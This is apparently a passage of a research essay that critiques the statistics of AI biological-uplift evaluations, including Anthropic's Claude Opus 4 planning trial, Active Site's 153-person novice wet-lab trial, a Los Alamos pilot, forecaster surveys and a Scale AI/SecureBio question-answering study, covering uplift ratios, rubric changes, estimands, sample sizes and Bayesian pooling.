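| 30% | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

Opus 4 would have reached the 2.8 limit if the control arm had averaged 22.5%. That arm had only nine people, so the average would have fallen that far if one of them had scored about 23 points lower.

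A more basic problem, shown in the right-hand column, is that the control arm's score of 25% capped the ratio at 4. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, pointed out that a fivefold uplift would require an average of 125%. They acknowledged that the scale might go above 100%, since Anthropic had not stated its range, but a percentage score from a rubric normally stops there. If this one did, perfect plans from every assisted participant would still have fallen short of the level that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk.

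Assisted participants could reach the 2.8 limit by scoring 70% on average. The trial could therefore clear a model or fail to clear it, but the ratio alone could never show that a model was dangerous. This is awkward because Anthropic's card describes human uplift trials as the typical way to establish that a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic gave an alternative criterion for significant risk, "raw uplift ≥ 0.8", but did not define it. There are at least three possibilities:

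- An uplift difference of 80 points. With a control score of 25%, this would require an assisted score of 105%, so it was also out of reach.
- The share of the assisted score that exceeds the control score, (*a* − *c*)/*a*. Ho and Berg suggested this formula, although they found it less natural than a simple difference. It makes 0.8 exactly equivalent to a ratio of 5, which would explain why Anthropic put the two side by side, but it has the same ceiling problem. Opus 4 scored 0.60 on this measure, and the highest possible value was 0.75.
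- An average score of 80% in the assisted arm. In the Sonnet 3.7 trial, Anthropic had preregistered this score as a sign of ASL-3 capability, and said that scores below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong.

Only the last of these was achievable. It also has the best support in Anthropic's earlier work, though "uplift" is a strange name for a score that isn't compared with the control arm. Opus 4's 63% would then lie between the two preregistered levels, which fits the company's verdict better than the ratio does.

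The ceiling also weakens Anthropic's claim that applying real-world limits to written plans was conservative. The claim makes sense if writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, because AI may then help more with the plan than with a real attack. But the ratio for real attacks could be very large, because few untrained people would succeed without AI. A rubric that gives partial credit raises the control group's score, which makes the ratio smaller.

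A ratio of average scores can be much smaller than the corresponding ratio of success rates, and Anthropic's limits make most sense for success rates. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack has five independent steps and that a person's score is their chance of getting each one right. At 25% per step, the chance of getting all five right is about 0.1%. At 63%, it is about 10%, roughly a hundred times higher, although the score is only 2.5 times higher. Real steps are not independent, and a single step that nobody can manage would leave both groups with no successes, so the example does not estimate the difference for a real attack.

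The trial provides little information about success rates. Every participant made a critical failure, so no plan in any arm would have worked, and the ratio of success rates is zero divided by zero. Even if nine people with Opus 4 all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 28%, at the 95% confidence level.

### What a change of rubric did to the result

Confidence intervals account for chance differences between participants, but not for the possibility that the rubric is too generous or too strict. Anthropic's results for Sonnet 3.7 show how much such an error can matter.

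Anthropic first measured Claude Sonnet 3.7's uplift in two trials that gave participants 12 hours across two days. External participants scored an average of 24% without Claude and 50% with it, while Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%. The uplift was about 2.1 times in both trials. When Anthropic reported the Opus 4 trial a few months later, it wrote that Sonnet 3.7's uplift was 1.53 times under Deloitte's updated rubric.

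The ratio fell by more than a quarter, and the change of rubric was the only reason given. This proportional change is nearly as large as the gap between Opus 4's estimate and either end of its narrowest interval in the table above. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's ratio by the same proportion, the ratio would have been about 3.5, well over the limit of 2.8. Anthropic did not change the limits when the rubric changed.

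The published results don't show which rubric was better. Anthropic has released neither rubric, nor the separate scores behind the ratio of 1.53. The original figure also combined results from different model versions. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* describes the trials as "small experiments" and says that the external participants used two preview versions of Sonnet 3.7, while the employees used either another preview or the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

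Changing the rubric can change the ratio even if it affects every plan's score equally. Suppose a stricter rubric removed five percentage points that every plan had earned for something trivial. The scores would fall from 25% and 63% to 20% and 58%. The difference would stay at 38 points, but the ratio would rise from 2.5 to 2.9 and cross the limit. A developer that uses ratios therefore needs to finalize the rubric before setting the limits, or recalculate the limits whenever the rubric changes.

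Inconsistent graders cause a different kind of error. Random harshness or leniency spreads out the scores and widens the confidence interval. Larger groups reduce this error but don't correct a rubric that is wrong for everyone. Anthropic acknowledged that human grading made its 33-question weapons test unreliable. It published no comparable assessment of the uplift trial, such as how closely two graders agreed when they scored the same plan.

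### Did the evidence justify the safeguards?

Ho and Berg examined the biological risk tests of eight AI companies, including Anthropic's trial. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They also criticised how little the companies disclosed. They considered some secrecy about the rubric reasonable because the rubric might help an attacker, but said this could not explain leaving out the range of possible scores.

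They nevertheless found Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the tests were too limited to establish whether the model was dangerous, but the results made the danger plausible. This is consistent with Anthropic's own position. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but wanted to "bias towards caution" where it could not rule the risk out.

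The precautionary argument is convincing for Opus 4 because Anthropic could remove the safeguards if they proved unnecessary, and said that it might, but nobody could reverse an attack. Weak evidence of danger is therefore enough to justify keeping the safeguards, as long as the evidence of safety is also weak.

Cautious safeguards can also block harmless requests. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports that Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched a later model, Fable 5, which had shown "significant uplift" in tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company then retrained the classifier to let through many more harmless requests.

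The same reasoning makes the decision on Sonnet 4 harder to defend, since a rule-out needs strong evidence of safety. Sonnet 4's virology scores fell in the range where Anthropic's own rules called for further evaluation. Its trial used a weaker version of the model, and the results may have been compatible with an uplift above the limit. In favour of the decision, Deloitte's specialists found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly less capable than Opus 4. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues more broadly that developers usually don't explain why their results indicate safety. Anthropic was also reassured by "no statistically significant difference" in a related trial of its safeguards, which had only eight people per arm.

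*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that within about three months OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had joined Anthropic in saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. The companies no longer relied on ruling out such capabilities to argue that these models were safe, so their case depended on whether the safeguards worked.

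None of this establishes whether a better plan makes a person more likely to succeed in a laboratory. Ho and Berg thought physical trials would probably be needed to answer sceptics who regard hands-on skill as the main obstacle. Anthropic had run a very small one in 2024, in which eight people followed basic laboratory protocols. It found no evidence of uplift, but participants in both arms did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to improve their results. By September 2025, the company was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

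## The 153-person laboratory trial of novices

Between June and August 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt some of the work involved in building a virus. About half could use AI models as well as the internet. The trial measured hands-on laboratory performance, whereas the planning trials had graded written work. Active Site published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Four of the 77 people with AI access (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three most important tasks.

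This trial is the largest and longest of AI uplift for novices in a physical laboratory, but its main result depends on the nine participants who succeeded. Much of the analysis is an attempt to learn more from the other 144.

### Participants, tasks and control conditions

Active Site recruited adults around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Of these, 81% were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The 127 participants who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100. The participants were therefore new to the laboratory but academically able, roughly the group that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold describes. They received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing the study.

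Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before random assignment, so the arms differed in their access to AI but not in their training. Participants then had 39 sessions of four hours each to attempt five tasks:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, as a warm-up;
- keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture);
- assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning);
- using cells to produce a virus;
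- measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

The middle three tasks formed the core sequence, and the primary endpoint was success at all three. The virus does not cause disease, and Active Site chose materials for each task that would not combine into anything dangerous.

Participants received an objective for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. However, Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified the cloning, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. The trial therefore does not show whether a novice could obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process.

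The control arm could use search engines, scientific databases, textbooks and videos. Active Site blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, including the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read online forums but not post, and they had no access to email or messaging, which might have let them ask an expert. In the exit survey, four people in the control arm admitted to using AI, and excluding them from the analysis did not change any conclusion.

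The assisted arm had the same resources plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Participants gained access to new models as the companies released them. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the trial ended, so the results mostly reflect slightly older models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.

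### Blinding and changes to the plan

An independent statistician assigned people to the arms using a public stream of random numbers, at times that Active Site had registered in advance, so no one could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient result.

Participants inevitably knew which arm they were in, but the people who assessed their work did not. Two couriers, who had no part in the assessment, collected the samples under coded names and combined those from both arms into one set. Instruments then measured each sample against a fixed standard, which left much less room for judgement than grading a written plan would.

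Active Site preregistered the trial, but changed several details later:

- On the second day, after few people had passed the warm-up, it introduced an easier standard for moving on. Anyone who still had not met that standard by the tenth day could move on anyway.
- Before anyone had submitted DNA, it reduced the required amount to match what the supplied equipment could produce.
- After the trial ended, it lowered the amount of virus required for success by a factor of five, because it had given participants too little material to reach the original amount.
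- It replaced its planned significance test with Fisher's exact test, which remains accurate when successes are few.

The third change matters most because it altered the primary endpoint. It is acceptable because Active Site made it before learning who was in which arm, so it could not have chosen a standard to favour one arm. The new standard was also easier, which could only increase the number of successes, and the trial badly needed more of them.

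### The estimand: which effect the trial estimated

In an eight-week study, some people will leave, miss sessions or ignore the AI, and the size of the effect depends on how the analysis treats them. Drug trials have the same problem, so regulators ask researchers to define an estimand, a precise description of the effect the trial sets out to estimate. Active Site's analysis plan followed the international guideline that defines the term, ICH E9(R1), which the FDA published as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021).

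| Part of the estimand | Active Site's choice |
|---|---|
| Treatments compared | AI models and the internet, against the internet alone |
| Population | Adults with minimal laboratory experience |
| Endpoint | Success at all three core tasks during the study |
| Events after the start that affect the result | People stop, withdraw or break the rules: count their results regardless |
| Summary | Difference between the arms' success rates |

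The fourth row covers intercurrent events, the guideline's term for events that happen after treatment begins and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. Active Site chose the "treatment policy" strategy, which uses everyone's result regardless of such events. A "hypothetical" strategy would instead estimate what would have happened if, for example, nobody had dropped out. A "composite" strategy would make dropping out part of the endpoint, usually by counting it as a failure.

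Twenty-five participants left early or attended fewer than 35 sessions, but the main analysis included all of them. It counted any task they hadn't completed before leaving as not completed, and kept their earlier successes. The published totals imply that four of the 25, two in each arm, had succeeded at cell culture.

The guideline treats withdrawal from a study as a source of missing data rather than an intercurrent event, because nobody can observe how the person would have done later. The distinction makes little difference here, because someone who has left the laboratory cannot complete a task in it, and an attacker who gives up has also failed.

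The trial estimated the effect of giving novices access to AI, whether or not they used it well. Two people in the assisted arm left within 48 hours without using any model, and some others barely used one. The estimate could be too low for a determined attacker, who might work much harder to get useful answers.

### Planning for 19% and observing 7%

Active Site based its sample size on simulated success rates. It assumed that 53% of the control arm would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at cloning and 42% at virus production. If the tasks were independent, about 13% would succeed at all three. But it also assumed that people who did well at cell culture would tend to do well at virus production, which raised the figure to 18.8%. It expected 40.4% of the assisted arm to succeed at all three.

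With *a* and *c* as the success rates in the assisted and control arms, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *c*(1 − *c*)] / (*a* − *c*)²

For a one-sided 5% test, *z*₁ is 1.645. For 90% power, *z*₂ is 1.282. The expected rates give:

*n* = 8.57 × (0.241 + 0.153) / 0.216² ≈ 72

A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 75, the figure Active Site used. It aimed to enrol 160 people in total to allow for dropouts.

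The control arm's actual success rate was about a third of the expected one. Cell culture went roughly as planned, with 55% succeeding, but only 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production. Starting from 6.6%, even a doubling of the success rate is a rise of only 6.6 percentage points:

*n* = 8.57 × (0.115 + 0.062) / 0.066² ≈ 350

The required number rises nearly fivefold because the difference between the arms, which the formula squares, has shrunk from 21.6 points to 6.6. The next table uses the more exact formula and the test that Active Site originally planned. Fisher's test has slightly less power.

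| Scenario | Control arm | Assisted arm | People per arm for 90% power | Power with 76 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 | 90% |
| Observed base rate, tripled | 6.6% | 19.8% | 111 | 78% |
| Observed base rate, doubled | 6.6% | 13.2% | 349 | 39% |

The trial would therefore have missed a doubling more often than not. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior researchers, a trial would need about 700 people to detect a doubling reliably, and this one cost $1.9 million.

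### What nine successes can rule out

The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is wide because, when success is rare, the precision of a ratio depends on the number of successes and hardly at all on the number of participants. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately:

√(1/successes in the assisted arm + 1/successes in the control arm) = √(1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 0.67

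Multiplying by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of about 3.7 in either direction. Active Site's more exact method gives a slightly narrower interval.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change such a result. Two more successes in the assisted arm would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. But the assisted arm would have needed 13 successes, a ratio of about 2.6, to differ significantly from the control arm's five.

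The uplift difference is more informative than the ratio, which the nine successes leave almost unknown. The difference was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to +6.9. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with an AI system that adds more than about seven successes per 100 novices, and the 21.6-point gain that Active Site had planned for is far outside the interval.

Which of these matters depends on the margin. Anthropic's limit of 2.8 for Claude Opus 4 suits a practical trial like this one better than it suits a written plan, and the upper end of the interval, 2.62, would just pass. But one more success in the assisted arm would have raised the upper end to about 3.1, so a developer could not safely rely on that pass.

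Biosecurity specialists had long disagreed about how much novices could do in a laboratory without help. The control arm provides a new baseline, which METR considers one of the trial's main contributions. It will also let researchers choose the next trial's sample size with much less guesswork.

### Cell culture in two analysis sets

Active Site also tested each core task and RNA measurement separately. Cell culture came closest to a clear effect. Active Site analysed that task both for everyone it had randomised (the full analysis set) and for the 128 people who met its attendance rule (the per-protocol set).

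| Analysis set | Control arm | Assisted arm | Difference (95% interval) | One-sided P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone randomised | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 13.6 points (−1.8 to 28.1) | 0.059 |
| Per-protocol | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 17.2 points (1.5 to 31.8) | 0.025 |

Only the second result is significant at the 5% level, but it is weaker evidence because the per-protocol set can undo the balance between the arms. It selects people by what they did after random assignment, which may depend on the arm they were in. If weak participants left the assisted arm because the AI didn't help them, while equally weak participants stayed in the control arm, the remaining assisted participants would do better even if AI made no difference. The arms lost similar numbers of people, 13 and 12, but the people lost from each arm may have differed. The FDA guideline warns that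 per-protocol results may be severely biased for this reason.

The per-protocol set also included anyone who had completed all five tasks, regardless of attendance. Inclusion therefore depended partly on success, although few people can have qualified that way.

Multiple testing weakens the result further. Active Site tested four individual tasks without a correction, reasoning that each involved a different skill. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would require a P-value of 0.0125 or less on each, and neither result meets that threshold. The correction may be too strict, as it was for OpenAI's trial, but a P-value of 0.025 on one task out of four is not strong evidence.

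The two analyses nevertheless give similar estimates of the effect, and their intervals overlap almost completely. AI access probably helped with cell culture, but the improvement could be anywhere from negligible to about 30 points.

The per-protocol result also deserves more attention when a developer is trying to rule out uplift than it would in an ordinary drug trial. People who leave early tend to fail in both arms, so including them makes the arms look more alike. This makes it harder to prove that a treatment works, but easier to conclude that it makes little difference. According to the guideline, analyses of everyone randomised are generally not conservative in trials that aim to show little difference. The best response is to reduce dropout, since neither analysis can fully correct for it.

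### How pooling the tasks gives a ratio of 1.42

The assisted arm had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The exception was cloning.

| Task | Control arm | Assisted arm | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |

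After seeing how few people had completed the core sequence, Active Site fitted a Bayesian model that combines all five tasks. It estimated that AI access makes success at a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The primary endpoint's interval happens to have the same upper end.)

1. Each person's result on each task is a success or a failure, which gives 765 results instead of 153.

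2. The model expresses the chance of success as log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For each person and task:

   log-odds of success = ease of the task + effect of AI on that task + skill of the person

   The middle term applies only to the assisted arm.

3. The skill term takes account of the fact that some people do well at everything. In the control arm, 14 people succeeded at cloning and 9 at virus production. If those successes were unrelated, fewer than two people would have managed both, but at least five did. Without a skill term, the model would treat several successes by one able person as independent evidence.

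4. The model treats the five AI effects as draws from one distribution, whose centre and spread it estimates from the data. This is called partial pooling. It is a compromise between analysing each task alone and assuming that AI has the same effect on all of them. Estimates based on few successes move furthest towards the average.

5. A prior distribution for each unknown quantity excludes only extreme values. Combining the priors with the data gives a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of values is. Active Site drew 4,000 sets of values from it.

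6. For each set, the model generates an imaginary new task and new participants, and divides the predicted success rate with AI by the rate without it. The average of these ratios is 1.42, and the middle 95% of them lie between 0.74 and 2.62. In 85.5% of cases the ratio is above 1.

For the core sequence, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The observed ratio was only 0.79. The model's estimate is above 1 because it uses results from individual tasks, including two outside the sequence.

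Whether pooling the tasks is reasonable depends on how well success at one task predicts success at another. If AI helps novices generally, for instance by explaining unfamiliar terms, the cell culture results are relevant to cloning, and pooling makes good use of them. If AI is good at explaining routine procedures but bad at working with DNA sequences, an average hides the difference, and an attacker stuck on the second kind of problem gains nothing from help with the first. Five tasks are too few to settle this. They also provide little information about how much the effect varies between tasks, so the interval for a hypothetical sixth task depends partly on the choice of prior.

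Active Site compared four versions of the model by testing how well each predicted results withheld from it. Versions with a skill term did far better than those without one. Partial pooling scored only marginally better than estimating each task separately, so the data barely support the model's most influential assumption, that effects on different tasks are related. The average effect was similar in all four versions, but estimates for individual tasks differed.

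The tasks also depended on one another. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before trying virus production, and they could choose how to divide their time among the available tasks. Some failures at later tasks may therefore reflect slow progress on earlier ones, and the model does not account for this dependence.

The figure of 1.42 is also higher than the ratio from a simple count. Across the five tasks, the assisted arm had 150 successes in 385 opportunities and the control arm had 129 in 380, which gives a ratio of success rates of 1.15. Part of the reason is that the same change in odds produces a larger ratio on a hard task than on an easy one. Doubling the odds raises a success rate of 33% to 50%, a ratio of 1.5, but it nearly doubles a success rate of 1%. The simple count gives most weight to the two easy tasks, where large ratios are impossible.

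Uplift on a typical task does not translate directly into uplift on a whole project. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, it would make success at all three almost 2.9 times as likely. The gain would be much smaller if the same able people succeeded at every task. The model usefully summarizes modest and uncertain help, but it should not replace the primary result because Active Site designed it after the fact.

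### Time, milestones and steps

A novice who finishes nothing in eight weeks might still have got further with AI. Active Site looked for such progress in three ways.

The trial measured time as the average number of days that people spent without succeeding, up to a limit of about 53 days for cell culture. This average includes people who never succeeded, which avoids the problem in RAND's hacking trial, where the speed comparison included only those who finished. For cell culture, the assisted arm averaged 33.3 days and the control arm 39.3, a difference of six days (95% interval 1 to 11). The other tasks showed no significant difference on this measure. The cell culture result is only partly independent evidence of uplift, because an arm in which more people succeed will also have a shorter average time without success.

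The time analysis uses a hypothetical strategy for dropouts. It removes people from the calculation when they leave, on the assumption that they would have done as well as those who stayed. According to the FDA guideline, that kind of assumption is often implausible.

The second measure was whether participants reached a preregistered milestone in each task, which was easier than completing the task. A larger share of the assisted arm reached the milestone for cell culture (75% against 64%), cloning (29% against 24%) and RNA measurement (18% against 9%). For virus production, the share was 13% in both arms. None of these differences was statistically significant.

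Active Site also divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, starting with whether a person began the task. The assisted arm was ahead on 21 of them. (Active Site reports 16 out of 17 in its summary.) These steps are not independent evidence, because the same people attempted all of them and nobody can reach the fourth step of a task without passing the first three, so an early lead tends to persist. The count also depends on which steps were chosen. For virus production, the steps included a much lower standard than the milestone, and the assisted arm led on that standard but not on the milestone.

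A second Bayesian model used these steps to estimate, for each task, the probability that AI access helped people get further. The estimates ranged from 81% to 96%. The model assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting past every step of a task by the same amount. This assumption is doubtful for cloning, where the assisted arm led at every step except the last.

Records of model use suggest why. In the cloning task, participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than the control arm but took about as long to request the correct ones, because the models often recommended the wrong materials and produced incorrect DNA sequences.

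Other records suggest that the models' text was a poor substitute for seeing the work done. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Two-fifths of the participants with AI never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

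The heaviest users of AI were not significantly more successful at cell culture. People who were struggling may have asked more questions, which could hide a benefit from using AI more. Only random assignment to different amounts of use or training could separate that benefit from the effect of struggling. Higher scores on the reasoning test clearly predicted success, with each additional standard deviation associated with nearly double the odds.

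### The Los Alamos pilot and the case for studying mechanisms

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, argue that the main purpose of an uplift study should be to make observations of this kind. They base this view on a pilot they ran. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the pilot, which involved ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. All ten had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, and could try twice.

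The apparent uplift depends on the endpoint. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without completed all the steps, a ratio of 3. After two attempts, the totals were four and three, a ratio of 1.3. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for three of the four with AI and two of the three without, a ratio of 1.5. Even if AI made no difference, a split of at least three to two in its favour would occur half the time.

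The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to word a question to the AI, so that everyone would try as much of the procedure as possible. This suits a study of where people run into trouble, but the researchers acknowledge that the pilot therefore cannot show how many would have succeeded alone.

Their main argument against significance testing is that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. The pilot did show things that a success rate would not have. In early tests, for example, a version of ChatGPT with vision and speech repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. A developer could use such findings to decide which kinds of answers to restrict.

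If people differ, however, a study should randomise more of them so that it can still estimate an effect. Active Site measured success objectively and tested a preregistered hypothesis, while also recording prompts, searches and progress through each step. Its control arm was large enough for comparison, which makes these observations easier to interpret. Without it, the AI group's slow start on cloning might have looked like a failure of the AI, but people without AI started even more slowly.

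The Los Alamos researchers suggest a different rule for choosing the sample size. The number of people in the assisted arm should be about one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the arm should have about 100 people, so that the study can observe uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one such case, and about 300 people would be needed for a 95% chance.

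They also recommend a task that almost nobody in the control arm can complete. Such a task is good for detecting whether an AI system gives novices an ability they otherwise lack. Five people in Active Site's control arm succeeded, so the assisted arm needed 13 successes for a statistically significant difference. If nobody in the control arm had succeeded, five would have been enough. But a very hard task is bad for measuring whether AI makes a rare success somewhat less rare, and low success rates deprived Active Site's trial of most of its statistical power.

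### What forecasters expected

Before the trial's results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Control arm | Assisted arm | Ratio of the two | Difference |
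|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | 15 points |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 points |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and virologists were furthest away, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for beginners. With so few people in each group, the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The virologists' medians imply the smallest proportional uplift, so they mainly misjudged what novices can do, more than how much AI helps them.

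The trial contradicts the forecasts less clearly than the gap between 27% and 5% suggests. Its confidence intervals include the forecast ratios of 2.0 and 2.3 but exclude the expected differences of 8 to 15 points. Forecasters were clearly too optimistic about novices, with or without AI, but they may have been roughly right about the proportional effect.

In the first survey, Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters for the probability that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The small change is sensible because the trial established a low baseline but left the ratio uncertain.

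The result also applies only to laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices who only had to answer questions did far better with AI than without it.

Active Site has said it intends to repeat the trial as models and users improve. Parry and colleagues asked what a repeat with newer models would find. If 25% of the assisted arm and 5% of the control arm succeeded, the median forecaster would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7%. A trial of the same size would have about a 97% chance of detecting that difference. But forecasters who knew the 2025 results expected only 7% of the assisted arm to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If 6.6% of the control arm still succeeded, a trial of the same size would have about a 25% chance of detecting the effect they expected in 2030. Reaching 90% power for that effect would take about 700 people in each arm.

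## Novices answering biology questions: how far a proxy task can be trusted

Written questions cost much less to run than laboratory work. In February 2026, the same month Active Site published its laboratory results, the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. In this study, 57 novices answered biology questions and solved coding problems. The paper reports that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Both studies used mid-2025 models, so a developer relying on the question scores would have judged those models far more helpful to novices than one relying on the laboratory trial.

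### The participants and the eight task sets

Ten participants, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, worked through the six written sets over two months. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python, and they usually did one coding task each.

| Task set | Content | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology procedures | 60 | 1.5 hours |
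| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical problems in work with disease-causing organisms | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Research skills, such as reading figures and DNA sequences | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| World Class Biology | Research questions in several parts | 20 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
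| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Coding, such as programming simulated laboratory equipment | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | One design problem in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

The ten people on the written sets alternated between working with and without AI, so each served as their own control. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 47 programmers to a task and one of the two conditions.

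Without AI, participants could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries. With AI, they could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received a third of all messages. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it.

Participants recorded their best answer every 30 minutes and could stop once they had made no progress since the last record. Most participants on the written sets were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The researchers cite this as a reason to trust that people without AI did not cheat. But this pay arrangement also gave those people little reason to persist with a question they found hopeless, which may have lowered the control score.

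### What "4.16 times as accurate" means

The 4.16 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of success rates. A person who answers 5% of questions correctly has odds of 1 to 19. The paper estimates that AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an uplift ratio of about 3.5. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87. From a 5% baseline, that corresponds to an accuracy with AI of 12% to 27%, or an uplift ratio of 2.4 to 5.3.

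The scoring rule also makes the ratio larger. In three of the sets, participants had to identify every correct statement in a list, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 55% of the time will get the whole question right about 5% of the time. If AI raises their accuracy on each statement to 77%, that rises to 27%. These figures are very close to the scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which were 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. An uplift ratio of 5.4 on whole questions may therefore reflect a rise in accuracy on each statement from slightly better than chance to about three-quarters. The real lists had between four and ten statements, so this is only an illustration.

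AI access improved the average score on seven of the eight sets. The exception was Long-Form Virology, where people scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that problem, and they suspect that much of the AI's usual advantage comes from finding such sources. The result fits that explanation, but only about 15 people did the task, and one part of it lacked a required instruction.

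### Ten people and hundreds of answers

A confidence interval covers chance variation, which here comes from which people took part and which questions they received. The answers are what statisticians call clustered. Answers from the same person tend to be alike because people differ in skill, and answers to the same question tend to be alike because questions differ in difficulty. An analysis that treats every answer as an independent observation will therefore make the interval too narrow.

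The standard adjustment divides the number of answers by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of answers per person, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in answers that comes from stable differences between people. Suppose ten people answer 40 questions each and *ρ* is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, so the 400 answers carry about as much information as 82 independent ones, and the correct interval is 2.2 times as wide as one that treats all 400 as independent. More questions would not help much, because with this *ρ* ten people cannot provide the equivalent of more than 100 independent answers. Forty people answering ten questions each would provide the equivalent of about 210.

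Alternating between conditions largely removes stable differences in skill, as in Meta's trial, but it does not remove differences in how much people gain from AI. Ten people answered all 206 of the study's written questions. If their individual gains have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the confidence interval will extend at least 7 points either side of the average gain, however many questions they answer.

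A mixed model handles both kinds of clustering. For its analysis of what participants wrote, the paper describes one with this structure:

result = average for the task set and condition + the person's general level + the person's own response to AI + the question's level + chance

The third term represents differences in how much people gain. The researchers planned to drop it whenever the model would not fit with it. They give no equation for the accuracy model that produced the odds ratio of 4.16, and say only that the estimate adjusts for variability. If that model also lacked the third term, the interval is probably too narrow. A true odds ratio of 1 is still very unlikely, because the gap was large on most of the sets.

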